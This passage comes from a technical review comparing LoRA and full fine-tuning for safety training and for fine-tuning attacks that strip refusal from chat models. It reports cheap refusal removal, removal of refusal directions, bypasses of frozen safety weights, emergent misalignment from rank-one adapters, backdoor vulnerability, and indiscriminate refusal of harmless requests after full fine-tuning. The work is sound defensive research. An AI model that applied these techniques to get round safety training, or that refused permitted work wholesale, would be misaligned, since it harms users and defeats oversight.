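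Full fine-tuning's near-perfect safety scores are partly misleading. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Llama's score of 9.3% means that it often failed to choose an answer. When Mou and colleagues read the responses, they found that the models frequently refused harmless requests. Some of the apparent difference in capacity between the methods therefore reflects how indiscriminately the models refuse.

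Rank was not the main limit on LoRA's safety gains either. Mou and colleagues also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With DPO, LoRA lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen only to 29.40%, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 15.95%. Training LoRA directly on safe responses had already lowered the rate to 7.80%, so the adapter could evidently be made safer than DPO made it.

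LoRA also worked when the jailbreaks were introduced in three batches, as they might be when developers keep discovering new attacks. The attack success rate against Llama fell from 18.30% to 10.80%, 5.75% and then 1.50%, while the model's MMLU score dropped by less than one point. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw rapid forgetting in sequential training, but it did not occur here, perhaps because all three rounds taught the same kind of response.

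### Testing the orthogonality explanation

The LoRA updates had a larger Frobenius norm than the full fine-tuning updates in most layers. Yet they moved the activations less on harmless instructions and more on jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues explain this by saying that LoRA puts safety into a subspace nearly perpendicular to the one the original model uses, so the two do not interfere.

As evidence, they compared the eight leading input singular directions of each weight update with the eight leading ones of the original matrix W, and recorded the largest of the 64 cosines for each matrix. Even in the matrices with the most overlap, this maximum was typically below 0.1 for LoRA, while for full fine-tuning it was generally above 0.4.

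LoRA's low overlap is roughly what random input directions, unrelated to W, would give. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest of 64 cosines between random directions is about 0.04 on average, and the largest among all 224 main matrices of a 32-layer model is about 0.06. LoRA starts with random input directions, so its low overlap can be explained without a special subspace for safety. The 0.4 for full fine-tuning is unusual, and it shows that those updates act on input directions that W already amplifies strongly.

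Low overlap with eight directions also does not rule out interference, because a square matrix of this size has 4,088 other directions. Even the weakest can matter, as Franco and colleagues found in attention heads.

A comparison between datasets gives the explanation somewhat more support. Mou and colleagues trained separate LoRA adapters on finance and on code, and both overlapped with W more and damaged general ability more than the safety adapter did. But three adapters are too few to show that overlap causes damage.

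Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the causal claim more directly by reducing the overlap. Adding a penalty on overlap during LoRA training made no significant difference. They also removed the parts of finished updates that involved W's 64 leading input or output directions, then scaled up what remained because the removal had made the models less safe. The best resulting model beat ordinary LoRA on mathematics and science. On the two coding tests, the method did slightly better on one and slightly worse on the other. If overlap were the main cause of lost ability, removing it should have helped more consistently, although ordinary LoRA had left little damage to repair.

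### Why the two sets of results conflict

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found no such advantage when they gave safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off between safety and general ability. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning and therefore tolerates less excess rank. But the three models in which Mou and colleagues found a large advantage were ordinary chat models too. The experiments differed in several ways:

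| | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Mou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Safety data | Harmful requests with refusals | Jailbreak prompts with safe responses |
| LoRA rank | 1 by default | 8 |
| Safety test | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
| Ability tests | Three short tests of reading and inference | Mathematics, knowledge, coding and conversation |

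The results could differ because the studies tested different abilities. In the regression model, LoRA's advantage depends on how complex the existing ability is, and a chat model has both simple and complex abilities. Solving MATH-500 problems is closer to the reasoning that LoRA preserved in the DeepSeek models than to the short reading tests where LoRA lost its advantage. Model size could also matter, since the smaller model may have less room for a change that doesn't affect anything else.

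The effect of rank fits the theory less well. According to the regression model, raising the rank should improve safety until the update can fit the new task, and should damage other abilities after that. Mou and colleagues found roughly the reverse. Very high ranks weakened the safety gain, and very low ranks reduced general ability slightly more than higher ranks did. These effects were small, and changing the rank can also change the size of the update, but the results don't support the idea that excess rank is what harms chat models. The theory also doesn't cover blanket refusal, which caused much of the damage from full fine-tuning in Llama.

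Training one chat model on both datasets and scoring it on both sets of tests would show which difference matters. Until then, rank 1 is well supported only for refusal training of reasoning models.

### Equal refusal with different changes inside

Refusal scores alone are a poor measure of how much safety training has changed a model. The two safety-only versions of Llama differed by 0.4 percentage points in attack success but by 44 points on MMLU. Even two models that refuse the same requests and answer the same questions may use different internal mechanisms.

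*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) examined safety fine-tuning in transformers trained on text from an artificial grammar. The fine-tuning changed the second feed-forward matrix mostly along its left null space, the output directions in which the original matrix produces no output. The update acted most strongly on unsafe inputs and less strongly on jailbreak versions of them.

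Safety training can add a new signal for harmful inputs while leaving most existing outputs unchanged, and a jailbreak can succeed by not triggering that signal. In principle, a single rank-one term could add the signal by reading from a direction that represents harmfulness and writing to a direction the matrix had not used. A model with only one such signal could refuse every undisguised harmful request even though its refusals were easy to disable.

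Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to train models whose refusals do not rely on one signal. Their method finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it from the activations, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then searches for another direction, removes both, and trains again, for up to ten rounds. Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, average attack success after this training was 1.6%.

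The method also works with LoRA. Coalson and Hong applied rank-128 adapters to all the linear layers of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, so they trained about 5% as many parameters as the models contain. Attack success and general accuracy were within about 0.6 percentage points of full fine-tuning. Compliance with harmless requests was higher with LoRA, rising from 95.2% to 97.2% in Llama and from 86.1% to 94.4% in Gemma.

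A further experiment on the fully fine-tuned Llama model shows that models with the same refusal score can differ greatly in their vulnerability to attack. Coalson and Hong compared their standard method with a version that removed only the latest direction in each round, so the model could keep using the earlier ones. Both models refused all 200 harmful test prompts. Removing all ten directions raised attack success to 1% in the model produced by the standard method and to 97% in the other.

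This experiment compared two training procedures, both using full fine-tuning. Rank-128 LoRA closely matches full fine-tuning in attack success, accuracy and compliance, but this does not establish that the LoRA models have equally independent refusal mechanisms. Removing the learned directions from both kinds of model would test this directly.

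## Evidence that low-rank fine-tuning removes refusal

LoRA can remove most refusals from chat models with up to 70 billion parameters, with little harm to their other abilities. When researchers tuned the settings of LoRA and full fine-tuning separately for this purpose, the two methods worked about equally well. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusal too. LoRA usually weakens it less than full fine-tuning does, but the comparisons did not train models to the same point with both methods, so the difference may have little to do with rank.

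### Llama 2-Chat 70B

Lermen and colleagues were the first to show, in 2023, that low-rank fine-tuning can remove refusal from a large model. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 70B on one GPU for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions. The fine-tuned model refused 5 of them, and 5 of 520 requests from a second test set. Its refusal rate on the first test rose only to 1.9% when they added 103 questions about copyright, a topic missing from the training data.

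Fine-tuning did not reduce the model's general ability. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag. Lermen and colleagues had similar success with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Fine-tuning was also much more effective than a simple jailbreak, which left the original models refusing 35–55% of requests.

They counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases. On the larger test, a human annotator also read all the fine-tuned model's answers and added the refusals that the search had missed. The count of 5 is therefore fairly reliable, while the original model's 744 could be slightly too low. Neither method measured whether the answers were accurate or detailed enough to be useful. The MMLU score is evidence that the model could still give competent answers, but not that it gave them to harmful questions.

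Lermen and colleagues do not state the rank they used, and they withheld their dataset and exact method to prevent misuse. Their experiment therefore shows that some low-rank update removes refusal in this model, but not how low the rank can be.

### Newer models

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, taking into account whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%.

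Fine-tuning on harmful data gave an average harmfulness score of 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 with full fine-tuning. This comparison is fairer than one that uses a single fixed recipe, because the search chose settings separately for each method and both had to preserve general ability. Both averages are close to 0.84, the highest for any kind of tampering, so the test could miss a difference in how much training each method needs.

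Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A model that has lost this much ability might be of little use to an attacker, even if it complied with every request.

Larger models were no harder to change. LoRA reached a harmfulness score of 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. The smallest models scored lower, mostly because their answers were worse. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model scored 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 0.84, though they refused almost equally often.

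*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-7B. After harmful fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA, attack success rates ranged from 72% to 79% on three sets of harmful requests.

### Harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal unintentionally. Lermen and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and found that a tiny harmful dataset could undo a model's safety training, and that harmless data could weaken it. Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting as one possible cause. Cao and colleagues' later measurements count against the simplest version of that explanation, because models with weakened refusal still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

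How much fine-tuning weakens refusal depends heavily on the type of data. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven chat models three times on each of five datasets, using rank-16 LoRA. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs on one set of general instructions, in 18 runs on another, and in 15 runs on programming instructions. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions had little effect, except that the mathematics problems weakened refusal in OLMo-2-13B. In the most extreme run, compliance in Ministral-8B rose from 24.3% to 91.7%.

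Compliance also varies by chance. Three runs with the same model and data typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26. With only one run per setting, researchers could easily mistake this variation for an effect of rank.

*HyperSafe* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, with the largest increases after training on instruction-following and common-sense data. People can do this kind of fine-tuning on ordinary hardware. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a typical rank-16 run on harmless data took about 78 minutes on a laptop.

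Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that two fine-tunes of GPT-4o-mini on harmless data, both run through OpenAI's service, each made the model less harmful. OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method, so the result can't be linked to rank. A safety evaluation appears in the service's logs, and OpenAI may have added safeguards that someone training an open model would not have.

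### Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found LoRA to be less safe than full fine-tuning. They studied LLaVA, which adds image understanding to an existing chat model through further training. A safety classifier flagged 247 items in the supposedly harmless training data as unsafe, so they removed these items and trained the models again. The table shows the share of harmful text requests that each version did not refuse, as measured by phrase matching.

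| Model | Full, original data | LoRA, original data | Full, cleaned data | LoRA, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 6.5% | 10.6% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| LLaVA 13B | 2.1% | 4.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

With the original data, LoRA was less safe at both model sizes. With the cleaned data, the gap almost disappeared in the smaller model and reversed in the larger one. Zong and colleagues conclude that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of harmful examples. But the differences are small, and the original gap in the 13-billion-parameter model was about 12 requests out of roughly 500. A difference in learning rate could also make one method pick up rare examples faster.

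Newer comparisons on harmless text suggest the opposite, that LoRA removes less refusal than full fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues trained two models with each method, using the same three instruction datasets and the same number of steps. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 34–59% after LoRA and 54–84% after full fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B complied with 3.1% before, 23–34% after LoRA and 41–71% after full fine-tuning.

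The learning rate for LoRA was ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, which is fairer than using equal rates. But LoRA changed only the attention matrices, and the comparison matched the number of training steps rather than how well each method learned the data. Full fine-tuning may have weakened refusal more because it changed the model more overall.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a much larger difference. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless instructions, using either rank-32 LoRA or full fine-tuning.

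| Training | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |

LoRA left refusal almost intact after 100 examples, and the MMLU scores suggest that this was because it had barely changed the model. At the batch size that Guo and colleagues used, 100 examples gave LoRA only about 20 training steps, and its matrix B starts at zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples had already lowered the model's MMLU score by 13.6 points, and after 5,000 examples the score was almost down to the 25% that guessing would give.

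The table shows that LoRA can weaken refusal while leaving most general ability intact. After 5,000 examples, attack success rose by nearly 39 points while MMLU fell by about 3. The same LoRA training raised attack success in Qwen2.5-7B only from 7.3% to 9.1%, so how much LoRA weakens refusal also depends on the model. No two rows compare the two methods at the same loss of general ability.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) illustrates how much the learning rate can affect comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning. It reports an experiment in training a text classifier to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 runs for each method. Full fine-tuning first led by about 2 percentage points, and the test for equivalence was inconclusive. After the learning rate was tuned for each method, LoRA led by 0.4 points, and the two were equivalent to within 1 point. The task was classification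 rather than refusal, but a poorly chosen learning rate could distort comparisons of refusal in the same way.

### Why harmless data can undo refusal so quickly

Guo and colleagues argue that refusal is fragile because it depends on a few very sensitive directions in the weights. They measured sensitivity with the Fisher information, which describes how much small weight changes alter the probability of a given answer. For refusals, the most sensitive direction in each matrix accounted for 49% of the combined sensitivity of the top 64, compared with 27% for answers to science questions.

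The Fisher analysis shows that refusal is sensitive to a few directions of weight change. Each direction is a pattern of changes to all the entries of a matrix, and that pattern can have any rank, so the result does not by itself show that a low-rank update can remove refusal.

Guo and colleagues also tried to find where in the model the change occurs. They copied the final layer's activations from the original safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying at the first word of the answer. They interpret this as evidence that the final layer causes the loss of refusal. But these activations almost completely determine the first word, so copying them would restore the preference even if the change had begun in a much earlier layer.

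Refusal is easy to restore after fine-tuning, which is better evidence that it survives in some form. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Fine-tuning had evidently left in place most of what the models needed to refuse, which also helps explain why a small update can switch refusal off.

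### Judging safety loss against capability

A model that has only partly learned its new task may look safer or less safe than it will when training ends. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should choose training settings by task performance, as developers do, and then measure safety. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA at ranks 16 and 64, and tested them after each of five epochs.

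The share of harmful answers generally rose during the first one or two epochs and then fell. Accuracy was usually highest at the end, so the version a developer would keep was often safer than an earlier one. In the most accurate version of Llama-8B trained on mathematics, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 68.5%, while the share of harmful answers rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. After training on science questions with worked reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 74.1%, and the share of harmful answers was 3.6%. On average, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe at the end of training as at the start.

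Differences in the training data partly explain why this seems to conflict with the large losses that Cao and colleagues found. All four tasks with measurable accuracy have a definite answer, and Cao and colleagues also found that training on such tasks mostly left refusal intact. The measurements differ too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted answers that a safety classifier judged harmful, and a model can comply with a request without saying anything harmful. When they trained on general instructions, the models generally complied more often than they gave harmful answers. In the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions.

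Automatic classifiers can also score a loss of ability as a loss of safety. After Qwen-8B was trained on multiple-choice science questions, the share of its answers classified as harmful rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. But the Qwen models trained on this task often answered safety questions with a single letter, and the classifier labelled many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Results can also depend on the test. Llama-8B trained on mathematics looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

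A good comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning would therefore give each method its best learning rate, train both to the same accuracy on the new task, and confirm that the answers are coherent. *TamperBench* comes closest to this standard for deliberate attacks, because it tuned each method separately and limited the loss of general ability. The comparisons of harmless fine-tuning by Cao and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues do not meet the standard.

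### Misbehaviour from a single rank-one adapter

A single adapter of rank one, the lowest possible rank, can be enough to cause emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow task. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this earlier finding by Turner and colleagues in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, and the share of misaligned answers it gave to harmless general questions rose sharply.

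When Rao and colleagues trained the misaligned model on safe financial advice, it recovered within 40 examples and then resisted a second attempt to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They also found no consistent link between misbehaviour and the sudden turn in the adapter's direction that Turner and colleagues had reported.

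The evidence on misbehaviour comes from eight questions with 50 answers each, scored by a language model, so small differences between training stages mean little. Rao and colleagues found that the model gave bad answers to harmless questions but did not become much more likely to answer a standard set of harmful requests. Emergent misalignment from a rank-one adapter is therefore evidence that such a small update can change behaviour broadly, but not that training at rank one removes refusal.

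Rao and colleagues also followed earlier work in giving this adapter a much larger scaling factor than their rank-32 adapters, so it could have a strong effect despite having only one direction.

Lower rank was not consistently safer in experiments that varied the rank. Drake and Eberstadt found more emergent misalignment at rank 1 than at rank 64. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) tested ranks from 4 to 512 and found that low-rank models lost more accuracy when an attacker had corrupted the training data to degrade overall performance, while high-rank models were more vulnerable to backdoors.

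### What a guarantee up to a given rank would require

For existing chat models, limiting rank alone could not provide the guarantee against LoRA that Lermen and colleagues hoped for. Removing a refusal direction takes only a rank-one change to each matrix, so the guarantee would fail even at rank 1 in models where removing that direction stops refusals.

A simplified model shows why the guarantee also needs a limit on the update's norm. Suppose that a model refuses an input x whenever

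m = wᵀWx

is positive, where w is a refusal direction of length one. Call m the refusal margin. An update changes the margin to m + wᵀΔWx, which is lower than m by at most ‖ΔW‖‖x‖. The model is therefore certain to keep refusing x if

‖ΔW‖ < m / ‖x‖.

For example, if the margin is 2 and x has length 10, no update with a spectral norm below 0.2 can stop the refusal.

Also limiting the update's rank would not strengthen this guarantee. The margin depends on the update ΔW only through the row wᵀΔW. The rank-one update w(wᵀΔW) gives the same row, so it changes the margin for every input exactly as ΔW does, and its spectral norm is no larger. In this model, if any update can remove refusal, a rank-one update with the same or smaller spectral norm can too.

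Several independent refusal signals would make refusal harder to remove, mainly by raising the norm of the change an attacker must make. Suppose k perpendicular directions each have margin m for an input x, and any one of them is enough to cause refusal. To stop the refusal, an update must reduce all k margins to zero, which requires changing the output by at least m√k. Four signals therefore require twice the norm that one does. A rank-one update can still make this change, because its single output direction can be a combination of all four.

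A single low-rank update can remove refusal for many requests if their inputs share a component. Harmful requests plausibly share one, since Cao and colleagues could separate them from harmless requests with a linear classifier in all 138 fine-tuned models. Limiting the rank would add much protection only if different harmful requests required unrelated changes to the weights.

Real models have many layers and nonlinear steps, so a usable guarantee would have to be more detailed than this inequality. It would need to specify:

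- which matrices the update may change, and the largest rank and norm allowed in each,
- whether the limits apply to one adapter or to the total change after several rounds of fine-tuning,
- which harmful requests it covers, and what counts as a harmful answer.

The definition of a harmful answer matters because refusal is easy to remove without making the model useful to an attacker. For example, a large enough rank-one update to a late layer can overwhelm the layer's normal output and make the model produce the same nonsense for every request. A guarantee about useful harmful answers would be more meaningful than one about refusal alone, but harder to prove.

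Lermen and colleagues proposed the guarantee as a goal but did not provide one. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues attacked 21 models and found at least one highly effective attack against each, but tests of this kind can only disprove a guarantee. Even a proven guarantee would not stop someone who has the weights, because they could exceed the limits or use full fine-tuning. A guarantee would be more useful to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, which could fix the rank in advance and measure the norm of each finished adapter before letting customers use it.

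## Whether restricting the update's directions protects safety

Restricting an update's directions can preserve refusal much better than limiting its rank does. In the best results, models trained partly on harmful examples stayed about as safe as they were before fine-tuning. But some methods are much more reliable than others, and some that worked in their inventors' tests failed when other people tested them. According to a recent theory, the curvature of the training loss defeats such restrictions, but the proof covers only unrestricted training, so it does not apply to the strictest restrictions.

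### What a projection guarantees

Methods that restrict the update's directions to protect safety first estimate a safety subspace, a small set of directions that supposedly carries safety behaviour. They then either project the update, removing its components along certain directions, or penalise movement along those directions during training.

Suppose that harmful requests produce inputs to a weight matrix that all lie in one subspace, and let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The matrix I − UUᵀ sends every vector in this subspace to zero. Placing it to the right of a LoRA update gives

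(W + BA(I − UUᵀ))x = Wx

for every x in the subspace, however large B and A become. If every updated matrix has its own projector of this kind, the guarantee covers the whole model. On the sampled requests, the first updated matrix gives its old output, so the next one receives its old input, and so on up to the prediction of the answer's first word.

A harmful request outside the sample is less protected. If the sampled inputs all lie along (1, 0) and a new request produces (0.8, 0.6), the update cannot act on the 0.8 but can act freely on the 0.6. In general, the update changes the output by at most ‖BA‖ times the length of the part of the input x outside the protected subspace. The words of the answer also produce new activations, which the guarantee covers only if they lie in that subspace.

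A projector on the left of the update protects outputs instead. If the columns of U are output directions, then

Uᵀ(W + (I − UUᵀ)BA)x = UᵀWx

for every input x. This would block the rank-one change that removes a refusal direction, provided that the direction lies in the protected subspace. But the update can still change every other component of the output, and later layers may respond to those. The protected component can change as well, if updates to earlier layers alter x.

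### Five designs

| Method | Source of the subspace | Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Weight difference between the aligned model and its base model | Keep the part of the update inside | After training |
| CSULoRA | The same weight difference | Keep the part inside, shrink the rest | After training |
| SaLoRA | A matrix's outputs on harmful requests and safe answers | Remove the part inside | During training |
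| GuardSpace | A matrix's inputs on harmful requests | Remove the part that acts on them | During training |
| RefusalGuard | Refusal directions in the activations | Penalise movement inside | During training |

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, projects the trained update only in selected layers. It requires the pre-alignment base model, which developers do not always release.

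Marchenko Breneur and colleagues designed CSULoRA as a gentler version. They estimate subspaces on both the input and output sides of each matrix and split the update into four blocks, according to whether each side lies inside or outside. They leave the block that is inside on both sides unchanged and multiply each other block by

1 / (1 + E/E_ref),

where E is the block's squared Frobenius norm and E_ref is that of the unchanged block plus 5% of the total. If the unchanged block holds 20% of the total and the block outside on both sides holds 60%, E_ref is 25%, and the outside block shrinks to 1/(1 + 2.4), or 29% of its original size. If nearly the whole update lies outside, it shrinks to about 5%.

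In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) apply a fixed projection to the output side of the update. They collect each matrix's outputs on about 300 harmful requests with safe answers, find the 32 leading singular directions of those outputs, and keep the update perpendicular to them. This makes training harder, so they also initialize A and B from directions that matter for the new task. Without that initialization, SaLoRA learned common-sense reasoning less well than plain LoRA.

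GuardSpace restricts the update's input directions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, run the original model on 520 harmful prompts and project the update onto the directions that these prompts do not use. They also initialize the adapter from the parts of W that contribute least on harmful prompts.

The guarantee is exact only if the sampled prompts leave some directions unused. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 520 prompts of eight tokens each supply 4,160 activation vectors, which can fill the whole space. The projector must then treat weakly used directions as unused, so the outputs on the sampled prompts change slightly.

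*RefusalGuard* does not restrict a weight update at all. It freezes the model and trains small low-rank edits to its activations, adding a penalty for the part of each edit that lies in the refusal subspace:

total loss = task loss + λ‖P(h′ − h)‖².

Here h and h′ are the activations before and after the edit, P projects onto the refusal subspace, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Even with this penalty, training can move the activations along refusal directions if this reduces the task loss enough.

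Safe LoRA and CSULoRA retain the part of the update that lies inside their subspaces, while the other three methods keep changes out of theirs. These rules do not strictly contradict each other, since the subspaces come from different measurements. But Ponkshe and colleagues found that alignment directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, which is a reason to doubt that an update inside the alignment subspace is safe.

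### Safety and utility compared with plain LoRA

The table compares each method with plain LoRA on the same data. The rows are not comparable with one another because the models, judges and tasks differ. The Safe LoRA figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested it against their own method.

| Method | Model and fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, method | Task score, LoRA | Task score, method |
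|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Llama-2-7B, four tasks, 10% harmful | 43.1% | 17.8% | 62.7 | 60.4 |
| GuardSpace | Llama-2-7B, four tasks, 10% harmful | 43.1% | 2.7% | 62.7 | 64.4 |
| SaLoRA | Llama-2-7B, common-sense questions, all harmless | 5.8% | 1.4% | 60.5 | 62.3 |
| CSULoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, instructions, 5% harmful | 60.6% | 1.7% | 83.0 | 79.2 |
| CSULoRA | Gemma-3-4B, instructions, 5% harmful | 48.9% | 1.4% | 84.4 | 85.8 |
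| RefusalGuard | Llama-3.1-8B, ten harmful examples | 70.5% | 0.9% | 76.0 | 67.0 |

GuardSpace has the most thorough evidence. When Zhang and colleagues removed the projector from a Llama-2 model trained on mathematics, the share of harmful answers rose from 3.6% to 52.0%. Removing the special starting point instead raised it only to 5.2%, so the projector provides nearly all the protection. The method also remained effective as they added more harmful data. With 20% harmful examples, 60.0% of answers were harmful under plain LoRA, compared with 2.4% under GuardSpace.

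GuardSpace's advantage in task scores is less certain, because it could come from extra capacity. GuardSpace trained 128 directions per matrix, while the plain LoRA adapters had rank 8 and changed only the query and value matrices.

Accuracy with RefusalGuard was 6 to 10 percentage points lower than with LoRA across two models and three tasks. RefusalGuard's penalty term seems to matter for safety, because the same kind of activation edit without it weakened refusal rapidly, as LoRA did.

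CSULoRA kept 60% of LoRA's gain in instruction following on Llama, and its gain on Gemma was slightly larger than LoRA's. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues identified refusals by phrase matching. They did not compare CSULoRA with shrinking the whole update by a similar amount, a comparison that would show whether the alignment subspace matters or only the size of the update.

### Results when harmful examples enter the data

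A fine-tuning service cannot assume that its customers' data are harmless. To study this risk, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues mixed 1,000 harmful examples into 19,000 ordinary instructions and trained rank-16 adapters on the mixture with several methods.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success | Gemma-3-4B, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Plain LoRA | 60.6% | 48.9% |
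| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 54.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Safe LoRA worked almost perfectly in one model and not at all in the other. Its performance depends on a threshold that determines which layers to project. At one published setting, Safe LoRA changed so few layers that the result was almost the same as plain LoRA.

SaLoRA did much worse than in the tests by Li and colleagues, who used harmless training data. They trained Llama-2-7B on general instructions at rank 32. The model then gave harmful answers to 31.7% of harmful requests with LoRA, 14.5% with Safe LoRA and 4.4% with SaLoRA. They also took their test requests from the same collection as the requests they used to build the projector, which probably made the test easier.

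The amount of safety data may explain part of the difference. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues built SaLoRA's projector from 64 examples instead of about 300. GuardSpace is also sensitive to this number. Its share of harmful answers fell from 24.8% with 120 prompts to 4.4% with 220. But Zhang and colleagues also tried SaLoRA in their own set-up, and it did worse than every baseline they reported.

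Harmful examples are also a harder test in principle. Training on harmless data weakens refusal as a side effect, so blocking a few important directions may be enough to preserve it. Training on harmful examples rewards compliance directly and can use any direction that remains free. In a matrix with 4,096 outputs, SaLoRA blocks 32 directions and leaves 4,064 free. GuardSpace instead weakens the update's effect on harmful inputs in every output direction, which should also limit what the model can learn from harmful examples if they resemble the sampled ones.

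Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested attacks and defences under the same conditions. They found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another phase, and that a defence's success depended on the model's architecture and prior safety training. Good results on one or two models are therefore weak evidence that a projection method will work on another model.

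### Freezing the safety-critical weights

Wei and colleagues tried a more direct restriction, freezing the weights they had identified as critical for safety in Llama 2 chat models during fine-tuning. The models resisted minor changes, but fine-tuning attacks still succeeded when they changed the model more.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is stronger than its compliance signal, and a harmful request produces a refusal signal of 2 and a compliance signal of 1. Freezing the weights behind the refusal signal keeps it at 2, but if training raises the compliance signal to 3 through other weights, the model complies even though its refusal mechanism is intact.

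They offer this as a possible explanation but have not traced such a pathway. The explanation would apply to any method that protects only the mechanism a model currently uses. Removing a few weights or directions may be enough to stop refusal, but many different changes can outweigh those weights or directions.

### The curvature argument

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning can damage safety even if it starts out in a harmless direction. Training directions are not random, and they change as training proceeds, so a calculation that assumes a random direction can understate this risk. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a random direction has on average only one seven-millionth of its squared length in any given set of 1,000 sensitive directions.

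Their argument has three premises. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start of training, and let H be the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move.

- Safety is sensitive to only a few directions in the space of all parameters, and it is sharply sensitive to those. Springer and colleagues measure sensitivity by the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix F.
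- The starting gradient g is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions, so the first steps of training barely affect safety.
- Curvature turns the path towards them. In symbols, ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, where P projects onto the sensitive directions and γ is a positive constant.

If training follows the gradient continuously for a time t, the parameters move by

−tg + (t²/2)Hg + smaller terms.

The second premise makes the sensitive part of the first term tiny. The third premise gives the next term a sensitive part that grows as t². Near the starting point, the safety loss is proportional to the square of the sensitive movement, so the loss should grow as t⁴.

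A model with two parameters shows how training can change a sensitive parameter even when its starting gradient is zero. Suppose changing y affects safety but changing x doesn't, both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −x + xy. The starting gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only x. After a short training time t, x is about t, so the gradient along y is also about t, and y has moved to about −t²/2. If the safety loss is λy²/2, it is then about λt⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the movement in y by about 4 and the safety loss by about 16.

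The second premise may not hold for real data. Li and colleagues prove in their SaLoRA paper that if harmless prompts activate the part of a weight matrix that matters for safety, the gradient overlaps with that part from the first step. Springer and colleagues treat this as a simpler case, in which movement in the safety-sensitive directions grows in proportion to training time t, and the safety loss in proportion to t².

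### Gaps in the proof

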